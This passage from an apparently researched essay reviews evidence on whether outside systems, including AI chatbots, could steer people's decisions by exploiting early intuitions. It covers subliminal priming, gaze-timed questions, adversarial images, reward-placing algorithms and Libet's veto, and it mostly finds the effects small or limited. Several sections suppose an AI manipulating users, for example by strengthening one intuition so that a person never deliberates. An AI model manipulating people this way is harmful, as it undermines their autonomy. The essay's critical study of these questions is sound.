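Research on faces comes closer to choices that matter. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, showed students photographs of unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. They compared these answers with ratings from people who had looked for as long as they liked. For trustworthiness, the correlation was 0.73 after 100 milliseconds (1 would be perfect agreement). Longer exposures did not improve it significantly, but mostly made people more confident.

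People saw the face for 100 milliseconds but answered later, so the result doesn't show that they make up their minds about a stranger in a tenth of a second, as is often assumed. Those who looked for longer only got more detail from the same photograph. If someone had told them that the man in the picture had returned a lost wallet, or stolen one, their ratings might well have changed. The experiment shows that people can form an impression of a face from very little visual information, but it didn't test whether that impression survives other kinds of information.

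Todorov, Mandisodza and colleagues (2005) linked such impressions to real elections in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*. Participants saw photographs of the two main candidates in races for the US Congress and said which looked more competent. The researchers left out faces that a participant recognised. The candidate most participants judged more competent won 68.8% of the 2004 Senate races, and judgments made after a one-second look at the faces predicted winners better than chance.

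First impressions can affect an election without deciding most votes. Suppose that most of an election's 1,000 voters have firm views about the parties, but 200 know little about either candidate and would otherwise split evenly. If candidate A looks more competent, and this raises A's share of the 200 from 50% to 60%, A gains 20 votes, or 2% of the total.

| Voters | Number | Votes for A without the faces | Votes for A with the faces |
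|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to A | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Committed to B | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Know little about either | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 520 |

A now wins by 520 votes to 480. If the faces moved nobody toward B, they changed 20 votes and left the other 980 as they were. If half of those 20 people then read about the candidates' records and went back to B, A would still win by 510 to 490. An early bias can therefore decide an election even if 98% of voters are unaffected and half of the rest later switch back.

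Small effects on voters can also make election results look very predictable. Imagine many races in which, without any effect of faces, the more competent-looking candidate would be equally likely to finish anywhere from ten points behind to ten points ahead. If faces lead only 20 voters in 1,000 to switch to that candidate, the candidate's margin improves by four points, enough to win every race that would have been lost by less than four. The share of races won by the more competent-looking candidate rises from 10 in 20 to 14 in 20, or 70%, which is close to the real figure.

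Many real elections are less close than these, so matching the real figure would take either a larger effect on voters or another explanation. For example, strong parties might recruit candidates who look the part, in which case appealing faces would be associated with victory without causing it. In *Looking the Part*, Lenz and Lawson (2011) used surveys from the 2006 races for senator and governor to test whether appearance affects voters. Candidates with appealing faces gained most among people who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television. This is good evidence that appearance influences voters, because party recruitment wouldn't obviously win over those people in particular. It also suggests that the influence weakens when people have other information.

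### Sweating before a bad card

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) described a well-known experiment on unconscious choice in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy*. Players turned over cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks paid $100 a card but carried heavy losses, so that ten cards lost a player $250 on average. The other two paid only $50 a card, but their losses were smaller, so that ten cards gained a player $250 on average. Nobody told the players this. The researchers measured small changes in how much the players' skin sweated, and regularly stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on.

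Before the ten healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat more when about to reach for one. They had a hunch by about the fiftieth card, and seven of them could explain the game by about the eightieth. Six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes never developed this sweating response. They kept choosing badly, even those who had worked out which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals, built up from earlier wins and losses, guide people before conscious knowledge does, which is part of the somatic marker hypothesis.

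Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague. Bechara and colleagues had asked players what they knew and felt about the game, and a player with a rough idea that one deck was costing money might not have mentioned it. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland repeated the game with much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and what the player expected to win or lose from it. When players chose well, they almost always reported knowledge good enough to explain their choices, and they often knew more than their behaviour showed.

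After the replication, the original study no longer shows that players made good choices before they knew anything. Bodily signals may still matter, since the patients' behaviour needs an explanation and a feeling could help people act on what they know. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review by Newell and Shanks (2014), found the same weakness in many other studies. Newell and Shanks argued that a test of awareness must be reliable, cover the information that guided the choice, come as soon as possible after the choice, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. Few of the best-known demonstrations of unconscious influence met these standards, and they concluded that psychologists had given unconscious processes too large a role in explaining decisions.

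Even on the original interpretation, the game is an odd example of a feeling fixing a choice. The decks that paid $100 were more attractive at the start, before the losses appeared. Healthy players learned to avoid them over dozens of cards and several minutes, so whatever guided them, conscious or not, responded to new evidence and overturned their first preference.

### Moral intuitions and second thoughts

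Moral beliefs might be a better example of feelings that reasons cannot change. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to defend them. His best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. When an interviewer reminds them that the usual objections don't apply, many still say it was wrong but cannot explain why, a reaction Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

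In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) questioned this reading of the interviews. Many of their participants didn't believe that the siblings would escape harm. Someone who thinks incest is likely to damage a family has a reason to condemn it, even if an interviewer insists that the story rules the damage out. Such people seem dumbfounded only if the researcher assumes they accept every detail of the story.

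Haidt's model also leaves room for change. He thought that people rarely change an intuition by reasoning on their own, but he gave a large role to other people, whose arguments and reactions can trigger new intuitions. A friend who asks how the law would treat Julie and Mark if they were strangers may make the case feel different. This both supports and weakens the argument about AI, because a chatbot could shift someone's moral feelings in the same way, but so could the next person they talk to.

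Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, found direct evidence that people can reverse a first impression, including the part they don't control. They told participants about a man called Francis West who had broken into his neighbours' houses, caused damage and taken precious things from the bedrooms. Participants disliked him, both when asked directly and on a test designed to pick up automatic reactions. When they learned that the houses had been on fire and that the precious things were children, their automatic reactions became positive. Other good news about West, which did not change the meaning of the break-ins, had a weaker effect.

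West is a fictional stranger, and a feeling someone built up over years would probably be harder to change. But Zajonc's claim that affective judgments tend to be irrevocable also covered first impressions, and here a single piece of information reversed one.

### Intuition and deliberation as rivals or partners

Much of this debate draws on dual-process theory, the family of views that includes Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. The theory is easily exaggerated into the claim that fast thinking always settles a choice before deliberation can. In one standard puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. On the traditional account, people reach the right answer only if slow thinking corrects the fast one.

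The psychologist Wim De Neys challenges that account in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which people answer a question within a few seconds, then answer it again with as much time as they like. During the first answer they also have to hold a pattern in memory, which leaves little capacity for deliberation. Some people correct a wrong first answer, but most people who end up with the right answer gave it the first time. Fast thinking can therefore reflect good reasons, such as arithmetic rules someone has practised for years. A voter's instant dislike of a candidate might likewise come from reading about the candidate's record last month.

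De Neys proposes that a problem can set off several intuitions of different strengths. If one is much stronger than the rest, the person feels sure and goes with it. If two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty has fallen far enough. On this model, a car buyer who feels only enthusiasm may sign at once, while one who also remembers his overdraft will hesitate.

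Under this model, an AI could try to exploit fast feelings by making one intuition so strong, and rival ones so weak, that the person never feels a need to think. This seems more realistic than reaching the brain before thought begins. The person might then act entirely on a first feeling, however much time was available. But anything that brought a competing consideration to mind, such as a friend asking about the overdraft, could lead them to deliberate after all.

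## Whether an outside message can exploit the early moments

An early feeling or leaning is useful to a persuader only if the persuader can cause it or steer it. The third premise is that an outside message can do this without the person noticing. Researchers have tried it with words flashed on a screen, questions timed to people's eye movements, pictures altered using neural networks, and games in which an algorithm places the rewards. The first three methods produced effects that are small or disputed. The games produced a much larger effect, but it built up over many choices and worked through rewards that players could see.

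### Words flashed too briefly to see

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed messages such as "Eat Popcorn" at cinema audiences without their noticing, and that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola had risen. Other researchers tried to reproduce the result and failed. Five years later Vicary confessed that the experiment was "a gimmick", according to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*. *Subliminal Priming*, a review published in 2018, still presents his figures, increases of 18.1% for Coca-Cola and 57.1% for popcorn, as if they were findings.

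Vicary's story was false, but a word that people cannot consciously see can affect them in a laboratory. Psychologists call this subliminal priming, where "priming" means that exposure to one thing changes how a person responds to the next. In 1996 Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in Science that an unseen word could make it easier or harder to sort a visible word by its meaning, for instance as pleasant or unpleasant. The visible word had to follow within about a tenth of a second, and the unseen word left no detectable trace on the next trial, so the effect could hardly last long enough to change what a cinema audience buys.

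A hidden word can influence a purchase only if something sustains its effect. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) tested whether a bodily need could do this. According to *Out-of-context and out-of-scope*, participants in the first experiment watched strings of capital Bs and counted how often one of the letters changed, while the screen briefly flashed the name of a drink. Those shown the hidden name "Lipton Ice" were more likely to choose that drink afterwards, but only if they were thirsty. The name seems to have brought one brand to mind for people who already wanted a drink; it did not make anyone thirsty.

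Bermeitinger and colleagues found the same pattern with tiredness. Only tired participants consumed more of a brand whose logo they had seen subliminally. Later evidence has been weaker. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Lynn Huestegge reports two experiments on thirst and a well-known drink. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect. In the second, the researchers made all 146 participants as thirsty as they could, and the hidden brand name had no effect on their choices.

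Even setting aside doubts about replication, the average effect is small. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between subliminal messages and people's choices was about 0.06. If two drinks were equally popular overall, this would mean about 53% of people who received the message chose the advertised drink, compared with 47% of those who did not.

Proving that nobody saw the message is also hard. Researchers usually ask participants to identify the hidden word, and count those who do no better than guessing as unaware. But on a short test, some people who glimpsed the word will score badly by luck. *How not to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) warns that many past experiments, including the writers' own, fell short of good standards for showing that an effect was unconscious. Some of the small effect may therefore come from people who partly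 saw the word.

The strongest evidence against irresistibility comes from a 2013 study by Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, telling people about subliminal advertising appeared to protect them from it. If a warning can remove an influence, that influence is not irresistible. The magazine suggests that people may also be less vulnerable when they are already cautious, such as before an expensive purchase. It adds that the warning in this study was obviously connected to the choice, and that nobody knows how long such protection would last.

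An attacker could use an ordinary screen. One that refreshes 60 times a second shows each image for about 17 milliseconds, so an app could flash a word for one frame and then cover it with a pattern. For this to work, the viewer would have to be looking at the right spot and already want something the advertiser sells. A chatbot that only sends text has no control over individual frames, although the company that makes the app does.

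### Visible words with hidden effects

Much of the alarm about priming came from experiments in which people could see the words. In the most famous, by the psychologist John Bargh, participants solved word puzzles containing terms related to old age and then reportedly walked out of the laboratory more slowly. They did not know about the supposed effect. If a handful of words could slow someone's walk, a chatbot that chooses thousands of words for each user might have a large effect.

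That result has not held up. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 15 tests of the effect in 12 studies published by 2012. Their results were so inconsistent that a new study could have found anything from a very slight speeding up to a slowing of one standard deviation, a huge effect. Independent studies with plans registered in advance have since mostly failed to find the effect.

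Small experiments help explain how such a literature grew. According to Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), the classic studies were too small to reliably detect even a real effect of 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose the true effect is 0.35 and a researcher compares two groups of 20 people. The result will be statistically significant only about one time in five. Because significance requires a measured effect of at least 0.64, any significant result that gets published will be at least 1.8 times the true effect.

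When an effect failed to appear, researchers also tended to publish the result as the discovery of a condition on which the effect depended, which is a reason for caution about thirst and tiredness too. A hidden brand name may influence only thirsty people, or there may have been no overall effect and one subgroup may have differed by chance. Huestegge's second experiment tested thirsty people directly, and its result is evidence for chance. More recently, *In Visceral Control* (2025) reports that people in a state such as hunger can still be influenced by a seemingly unrelated prime if the choice is relevant to that state. In its example, hungry people exposed to the colour orange chose differently among foods but not among other products.

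Context can still affect thought. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually*, most people who have just seen a series of scrambled religious words turn OGD into "god" and overlook "dog". The essay compares such effects to optical illusions, which can be powerful in the right picture but rarely mislead anyone for long, since a person can move, squint or look again. It also argues that people start to think carefully when they notice that somebody is trying to fool them. This plausibly explains why a warning would help, but a persuader who gives no sign of trying to fool anyone would not trigger this caution.

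### Asking at the right moment

A persuader could control when the person has to choose, without changing the options. Undecided people tend to look back and forth between options, and at any moment they are probably considering the one they are looking at. So if the question arrives while they are looking at one option, they might be leaning towards it.

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tried this with moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, one on each side of a screen, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The computer secretly picked one answer at random as the target. Once a participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds in total, and at the other answer for at least 250, both answers disappeared and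 the participant had to choose. If this didn't happen within three seconds, the participant had to choose anyway.

The first 20 people tested in this way chose the target on 58.2% of trials, and a further 21 did so on 55.4%. In interviews afterwards, nobody suspected that their eye movements had controlled the timing. The second group rated the questions' importance at an average of 4.9 out of 7, so they did not regard them as trivial.

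These percentages leave out the trials that timed out, which can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose someone has already made up their mind on 100 questions. The random target will match their opinion on about 50 of them, and on those they look at the target long enough to trigger the prompt. On the other 50 they mostly look at the answer they prefer, so they trigger the prompt on only 30. In the 80 triggered trials, they chose the target 50 times, or 62.5%, even though the timing changed nothing.

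Newell and Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018 after running their own version of the experiment. The timing biased some simple perceptual judgments, but the effect disappeared for moral questions once they counted every trial. Falandays and Spivey (2020) tested the effect again in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions, because the questions came from a study in another country. They therefore selected 36 moral questions on which students at their own university were almost evenly split, and tested 56 students.

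| Experiment on moral questions | Trials left out | Target chosen, leaving those trials out | Target chosen, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, first test of the timing | 15.8% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| Pärnamets and colleagues, second test | 9.9% | 55.4% | 53.3% |
| Falandays and Spivey | 23.6% | 62.7% | 52.3% |

The last column is the fair test, and there the original effect was smaller but still present. In the replication, 52.3% amounts to less than one extra answer for the target in 36 questions. This difference from chance was statistically significant in a simple test, but not in a more careful one that allowed for differences between participants and between questions. Overall, the evidence is compatible with a tiny effect or none.

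If the effect is real, Falandays and Spivey's explanation would limit it to questions on which people are torn. They supported this explanation with a simulation in which looking at an option strengthens the preference for it. But the simulation chose the target 55% of the time even when one option was clearly better, while the students chose it only 49% of the time on ordinary factual and opinion questions.

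*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* describes how such timing might matter in daily life. A woman who has given up veal for moral reasons is reading a menu, and her eyes move between the veal and the chicken. The waiter arrives while she is looking at the veal, and she orders it. A second or two later, she might have ordered the chicken. Unlike the participants in these experiments, though, she can ask for another minute or call the waiter back. The participants' answers also had no consequences, and none of the researchers tested whether people who knew about the timing would resist its effect.

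An attacker would need to track the person's gaze, know where each option is, and demand an answer at a precise moment. Pärnamets and colleagues used a calibrated tracker that their program checked every 10 milliseconds, and they suggested that portable eyewear might one day be used to time messages to shoppers. Rosenberg's AI glasses could supply the tracking, but they could not impose a three-second deadline on a man choosing a car.

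### Pictures altered to fool machines

An image-recognition network can mislabel a photograph of an elephant as a clock after someone makes tiny changes to the pixels. A computer finds these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the network's answer and repeatedly adjusting the picture to make "clock" more likely. A limit on how far any pixel may change keeps the picture looking much the same to a person. Computer scientists call the result an adversarial image, and for years they assumed that such changes had no effect on people.

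Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that altered pictures can slightly influence what people see. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Participants made more mistakes when the researchers added a pattern meant to shift the picture towards the wrong label than when they added the same pattern upside down. These changes were fairly large and might simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

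The later experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. In one of them, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one version to push a neural network towards classifying it as a cat, and the other towards a truck. Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. With the smallest changes, of at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they picked the "cat" version 52% of the time. A neural network not used to create the images picked it 85.3% of the time. Across all the sizes of change tested, people picked it about 56% of the time.

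Participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed from cats to trucks, so they were not just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture. They also had time to look, so the effect doesn't depend on the first fraction of a second of viewing. But in an earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with machines about adversarial images was weak and fell almost to chance in better-controlled tests. They studied other kinds of images, and the newer experiments were designed to detect a much fainter influence.

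The experiments could detect this influence because of a design that bears little resemblance to persuasion. Participants saw two nearly identical pictures and had to choose one with no sensible basis for the choice. When Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people a single altered picture and asked what it was, the visible object, such as an omelette, easily outweighed the hidden alteration toward another, such as a cat. People made relatively few errors, even with the largest changes used in the untimed experiments.

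Veerabadran and colleagues still worry about misuse, since a weak effect on each person could add up across a population. They showed that altering a picture can make it look slightly more cat-like, and they say it remains an open question whether the same method could make a politician's face look more trustworthy in a photograph. If it could, it would affect the kind of quick impression that influences voters who know little about the candidates, though those voters could still read about a candidate's record.

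This attack requires the least access to its victim. Anyone with a computer, some freely available neural networks and a way to publish pictures could attempt it, without sensors or any knowledge of the individual. It may also become more effective as networks improve. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two types of network and found that people reliably responded more to pictures altered with a newer design, which relies more on shapes, as human vision does. Participants did not know how the pictures had been made, and nobody has shown whether knowing would help them resist the effect. A warning might make people distrust a photograph, but they still would not know which pixels to ignore.

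### Steering choices by controlling the rewards

The largest effects come from a method that hides nothing on the screen. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a game in which players repeatedly choose between a left and a right square. After each choice, they see a smiling face if they won one cent and a sad face if they won nothing. Before each choice, an algorithm decides which squares, if any, will pay. It is designed to get players to choose one side, the target, as often as possible. But it must place exactly 25 rewards on each side over the whole game, so it cannot simply place more on the target.

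Dezfouli and colleagues built the algorithm in two stages. They first trained a neural network on the records of 484 people who had played a similar game, to predict a player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. They then trained a second network against this simulated player, because training against real people would have been too slow and expensive. Over many thousands of games, the second network learned which placements of rewards led the simulated player to choose the target. When 157 real people played against the finished system, they chose the target 70% of the time.

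The system achieved this mainly by controlling what players learned. It placed rewards on the target early on and when the player was likely to choose it. It placed rewards on the other side when the player was unlikely to look there, which used them up unseen. Suppose a player chooses the target 70 times and finds 20 of its 25 rewards, then tries the other side 30 times and finds only 5. The target has produced a reward on 29% of attempts and the other side on 17%. Preferring the target is a reasonable response to that evidence, but the player is misled because the system selected the evidence.

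A simpler algorithm did about as well in a later contest. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes an academic competition to bias people's choices, in which teams could use mathematical models or psychological principles. The game was of the same kind, with 100 choices and 25 one-cent rewards on each side, and 3,521 people took part. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes its authors' entry, which was based on the idea that people enjoy finding regularities. As long as a player stayed with the target, rewards appeared there at regular and slowly lengthening intervals. If the player tried the other side, the pattern stopped and restarted only after the player returned.

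The 262 people who played against Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than against any other entry. The standardized effect size was 1.16, which is very large for psychology. They contrast it with a recent estimate of 0.04 for the average "nudge", a small change in how someone presents options, after correction for unpublished failures. Two slightly different versions of the algorithm gave almost identical results, which makes a fluke unlikely. However, the effect varied considerably between players, and some showed only a weak preference for the target.

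This result partly supports the third premise, because an outside system steered people's choices without their knowing that it was trying to. But players knew nothing about the two sides in advance and could learn only from the rewards that the algorithm let them find. Someone choosing between two banks can read the terms, ask a relative or check a comparison site. The stakes were also tiny: players with little preference for either side collected 28 rewards on average and the others 24.6, so being steered cost about three and a half cents. Larger sums might make people explore more, but might also make them stick with the side that seemed to be paying.

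The effect probably depends on players not knowing the rules, though neither group tested this. A player who knew that each side held exactly 25 rewards would have good reason to keep trying a side that had given few so far, because it would have more left. The effect does not depend on acting before awareness, because players saw each result and had time to think about it.

Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues came closer to exploiting split-second reactions. Participants pressed a key whenever they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 trials. The algorithm arranged the order of the shapes to cause as many errors as possible. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The algorithm added only about two errors in 350 trials, though Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the task gave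 it little scope to influence responses.

In the third experiment, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the partner, an algorithm, determined how much to return. One version of the algorithm was trained to make as much money as it could. It repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. Human swindlers have long used the same method. The investors saw every repayment but didn't know the plan. Another version, trained to make the two sides' final earnings as equal as possible, narrowed the gap, so the same technique can also benefit the people it influences.

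An attacker who wanted to copy these results would need to control a person's rewards, record their choices, and have a lot of data on how people behave in that setting. Dezfouli and colleagues found in simulations that an algorithm trained to steer people lost most of its power over a simpler artificial learner, which chose the target only 55% of the time. A platform that decides which posts attract attention or which purchases earn a discount has something like this control over rewards and often has the data, and it does not need to know anything about its users' brains.

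### Reading a brain and writing a message

The eye-movement experiments come closer than the rest of this research to the most dramatic version of the threat, in which a machine detects a choice as it forms in the brain and intervenes before the person is aware of it. Such a machine would have to record a signal from the body, interpret it correctly on a single occasion, and deliver a response in time to push the person in the intended direction. A system that writes persuasive messages only has to choose and deliver the words, and it can take as long as the conversation allows.

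The short time available severely limits what a message could do. Suppose a headset could tell 600 milliseconds in advance that someone was about to press a button, and needed 100 milliseconds to process the signal and respond. An adult reading 240 words a minute would read two words in the remaining half second. That is enough time for "stop" or a flash of colour, but not for a reason to buy a different car. Even a short network delay can matter. In the task with common and rare shapes, Dezfouli and colleagues had to run their algorithm in each participant's web browser because sending data to a server and back took too long.

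Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict button presses several seconds ahead, which seems to give an outside message more time to act. But the predictions were only modestly accurate, and they came from analysing the scans after people had chosen. Even someone who could correctly predict "left" in advance would still not know what to show the person to make them press "right".

Someone who types "I like it, but I'm worried about the running costs" tells a sales agent far more about how to change their mind than any of these recordings could. A language model can use that sentence without a sensor, and progress in language models makes it better at doing so but does little to improve the signal from a scalp electrode. A company could combine the two, for example in glasses that track a wearer's gaze while an AI talks to them. To find out whether the tracking made the product more persuasive,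 researchers would have to compare it with the same AI without tracking.

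## Whether a person can still stop or change course

A message may tilt someone's choice in the first half second, but the person then goes on thinking. The fourth premise is that this thinking comes too late to stop or reverse the result. Libet's experiment is the usual source of that idea, but Libet himself believed that people can consciously veto an act in its last moments. Later researchers have measured how late people can stop.

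### Libet's veto

In *Do We Have Free Will?*, Libet calculated that a person has about 100 milliseconds to block an urge after noticing it. By his corrected figure, participants became aware of their intention about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active. During the last 50 milliseconds, the motor cortex is already activating the spinal nerve cells that drive the muscle, and the rest of the brain can no longer intervene.

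Some of Libet's participants said they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. He had no brain recordings of these occasions, because his computer saved a recording only when the muscle became active. He and his colleagues therefore asked people to prepare to move at an agreed time but cancel the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential built up even though they didn't move. This shows that people can prepare a movement without making it, but it is weaker evidence about spontaneous urges, because the participants knew in advance when they were meant to move.

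A well-known objection is that the veto must have unconscious causes too. Libet held that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of anything. If that applies to the decision to veto, unconscious processes start the veto just as they start the act, and the person becomes aware of both afterwards. A further conscious check on the veto would face the same problem. One response, which Libet attributed to Max Velmans, is that a veto with an unconscious origin is still the person's own choice. Libet rejected this, arguing that we don't hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure and have no more reason to call other unconsciously produced acts free.

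He proposed instead that a veto is a form of control and differs from merely becoming aware of a wish to act. Unconscious processes might supply the considerations for and against an act, but the person could consciously accept or reject them. He said no experiment ruled this out.

In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for an unconscious precursor of the decision to hold back. Thirteen people pressed a key after a coloured cue, which told them to press at once, to wait very briefly, or to choose freely between the two. When they chose freely, a brain signal recorded shortly before the cue was stronger if they went on to press quickly than if they held back. When they followed an instruction, the signal showed no detectable difference between the two responses. The evidence is thin because the group was small and people only delayed their response instead of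 cancelling it. The free-choice difference was also statistically significant in only one of three 50-millisecond windows. Still, Libet had no evidence for a veto without unconscious causes, and it would be surprising if decisions to hold back were the only ones that earlier brain activity did not influence.

People can resist an influence even if Libet was wrong about this. A woman about to send an angry email might notice that it is addressed to her whole department and stop. Unconscious processes may produce her decision to stop, but she still doesn't send the email. The objection to Libet is about whether her veto is free in his sense, but the fourth premise is about whether a warning or a second thought can change what she does. The unconscious origin of second thoughts would help a persuader only if the persuader could also control the processes that produce them.

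### A duel with a brain-reading computer

To find out whether people can stop a movement after the readiness potential has begun, researchers have to detect the potential before the movement happens. *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) describes an experiment that did this. The researchers recruited twelve people but dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for a computer to detect reliably.

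Each participant sat with one foot near a pedal. When a circle on a screen turned green, they waited two seconds and then pressed the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They won a point by pressing while it was green and lost one by pressing after it turned red.

In the first stage, the red light came at random times. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. In the second and third stages, the program checked the EEG every 10 milliseconds and turned the circle red when it detected a readiness potential. Before the third stage, the researchers told participants that the computer would try to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable.

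| Outcome of the trial | Stage 1: random red lights | Stage 2: program controls the light | Stage 3: participants know about the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed with no red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after a red light, but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after a red light | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

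In the second row, people pressed after a red light far more often when the program controlled it. But sensors on the calf showed that in most of these cases the light turned red after the muscle was already active, so the result is weaker evidence against self-control than it first appears. When people began to move and then stopped, the light had turned red somewhat earlier, from about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When it turned red earlier than that, people hardly ever moved.

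Schultze-Kraft calls this limit of about 200 milliseconds a point of no return. A stop signal that arrives later cannot prevent the movement from starting. A second point of no return comes after the muscle becomes active, and once past it the person cannot avoid completing the press. Participants took 316 milliseconds on average to complete the movement, so they sometimes had time to stop partway.

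The team checked whether so few movements followed early red lights simply because the program rarely detected a real movement that early. On 40% of trials in the last two stages, they left the light green and just recorded when the program would have changed it. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, so the program could detect some movements in time for people to cancel them.

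The trials with a red light and no movement were still ambiguous, because some were probably false alarms. The researchers therefore looked for another sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms before movement. A second program detected it with 58.9% accuracy before these red lights and 50.5% before random ones, where chance was 50%. Some participants had therefore probably begun to prepare a movement and cancelled it, but it is not known how often this happened.

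The 200 milliseconds also include the time people need to see the red light and react to it. A signal takes only about 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf, so the movement itself may be unstoppable for only part of that time. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used tones instead of a light, put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action. The limit also varies from one movement to the next, according to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (2016), a review by Blankertz, Acqualagna, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues.

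When participants tried to be unpredictable, they did no better against the program, and their readiness potentials looked the same as before. They could not control this brain signal, at least without more practice, but they could often stop themselves from pressing the pedal.

### How quickly people can stop

Psychologists also study stopping with the stop-signal task, which *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains. Participants see an arrow and press the matching key as fast as they can. On about a quarter of trials, a second signal follows, which means they should not press. The computer presents this signal later after each successful stop and earlier after each failed one, until people stop about half the time.

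Researchers cannot observe when someone finishes stopping, so they estimate it by modeling stopping as a race between a process that produces the response and one that stops it. Suppose half of a person's ordinary responses take less than 550 milliseconds, and the person stops half the time when the stop signal comes 350 milliseconds after the arrow. The stopping process must then finish about 550 milliseconds after the arrow, so it takes about 200 milliseconds, a duration called the stop-signal reaction time.

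Raud, Thunberg and Huster (2022), in *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping*, estimated that 46 healthy young adults took an average of 199 milliseconds to stop a movement after a stop signal, with individual estimates from 120 to 264. They warn that such estimates can be inaccurate when the race model's assumptions fail, so they also recorded activity in the thumb muscles. In some successful stops, the muscle had begun to contract, and its activity started to fall 165 milliseconds after the stop signal. *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* reports slight muscle activity in about half of the successful stops by ten people. People can therefore stop some movements even after the command has reached the muscle.

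### Reversing a choice in mid-movement

People can also switch to the other option after they start to act. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (2009), Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues asked three people to watch a cloud of moving dots and push a handle to a left or right target to show which way the dots were drifting. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials, participants started towards one target, then curved round to the other. Most of these reversals corrected a mistake, and they improved the accuracy of all three participants.

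Resulaj and colleagues explain that people could improve on a choice without seeing anything new because information takes 300 to 400 milliseconds to pass from the eye through the decision to the hand. The last few hundred milliseconds of dots came too late to affect the first choice, but the brain was still processing them when the hand started to move. In the researchers' model, the hand starts to move when evidence reaches a threshold. Evidence keeps accumulating after that, and the hand changes direction if the total reaches a second threshold on the opposite side before a deadline.

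In Schurger's accumulator model, the decision to move happens at the crossing of a threshold. A person can still revise the choice after that, so the crossing does not necessarily end the choice.

*A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* (Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues, 2012) reported similar reversals in 14 people, with four options as well as two. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that people sometimes reversed a choice even without extra evidence to process, mostly after a slow first response. All these reversals happened within a single short movement. National Geographic's *Why people change their minds at the last second* noted that it was unclear how the model would apply to longer decisions, especially those that involve memory. Cancelling a holiday after checking a bank balance is probably quite different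 from changing the course of a hand movement.

### An early bias and a forty-second purchase

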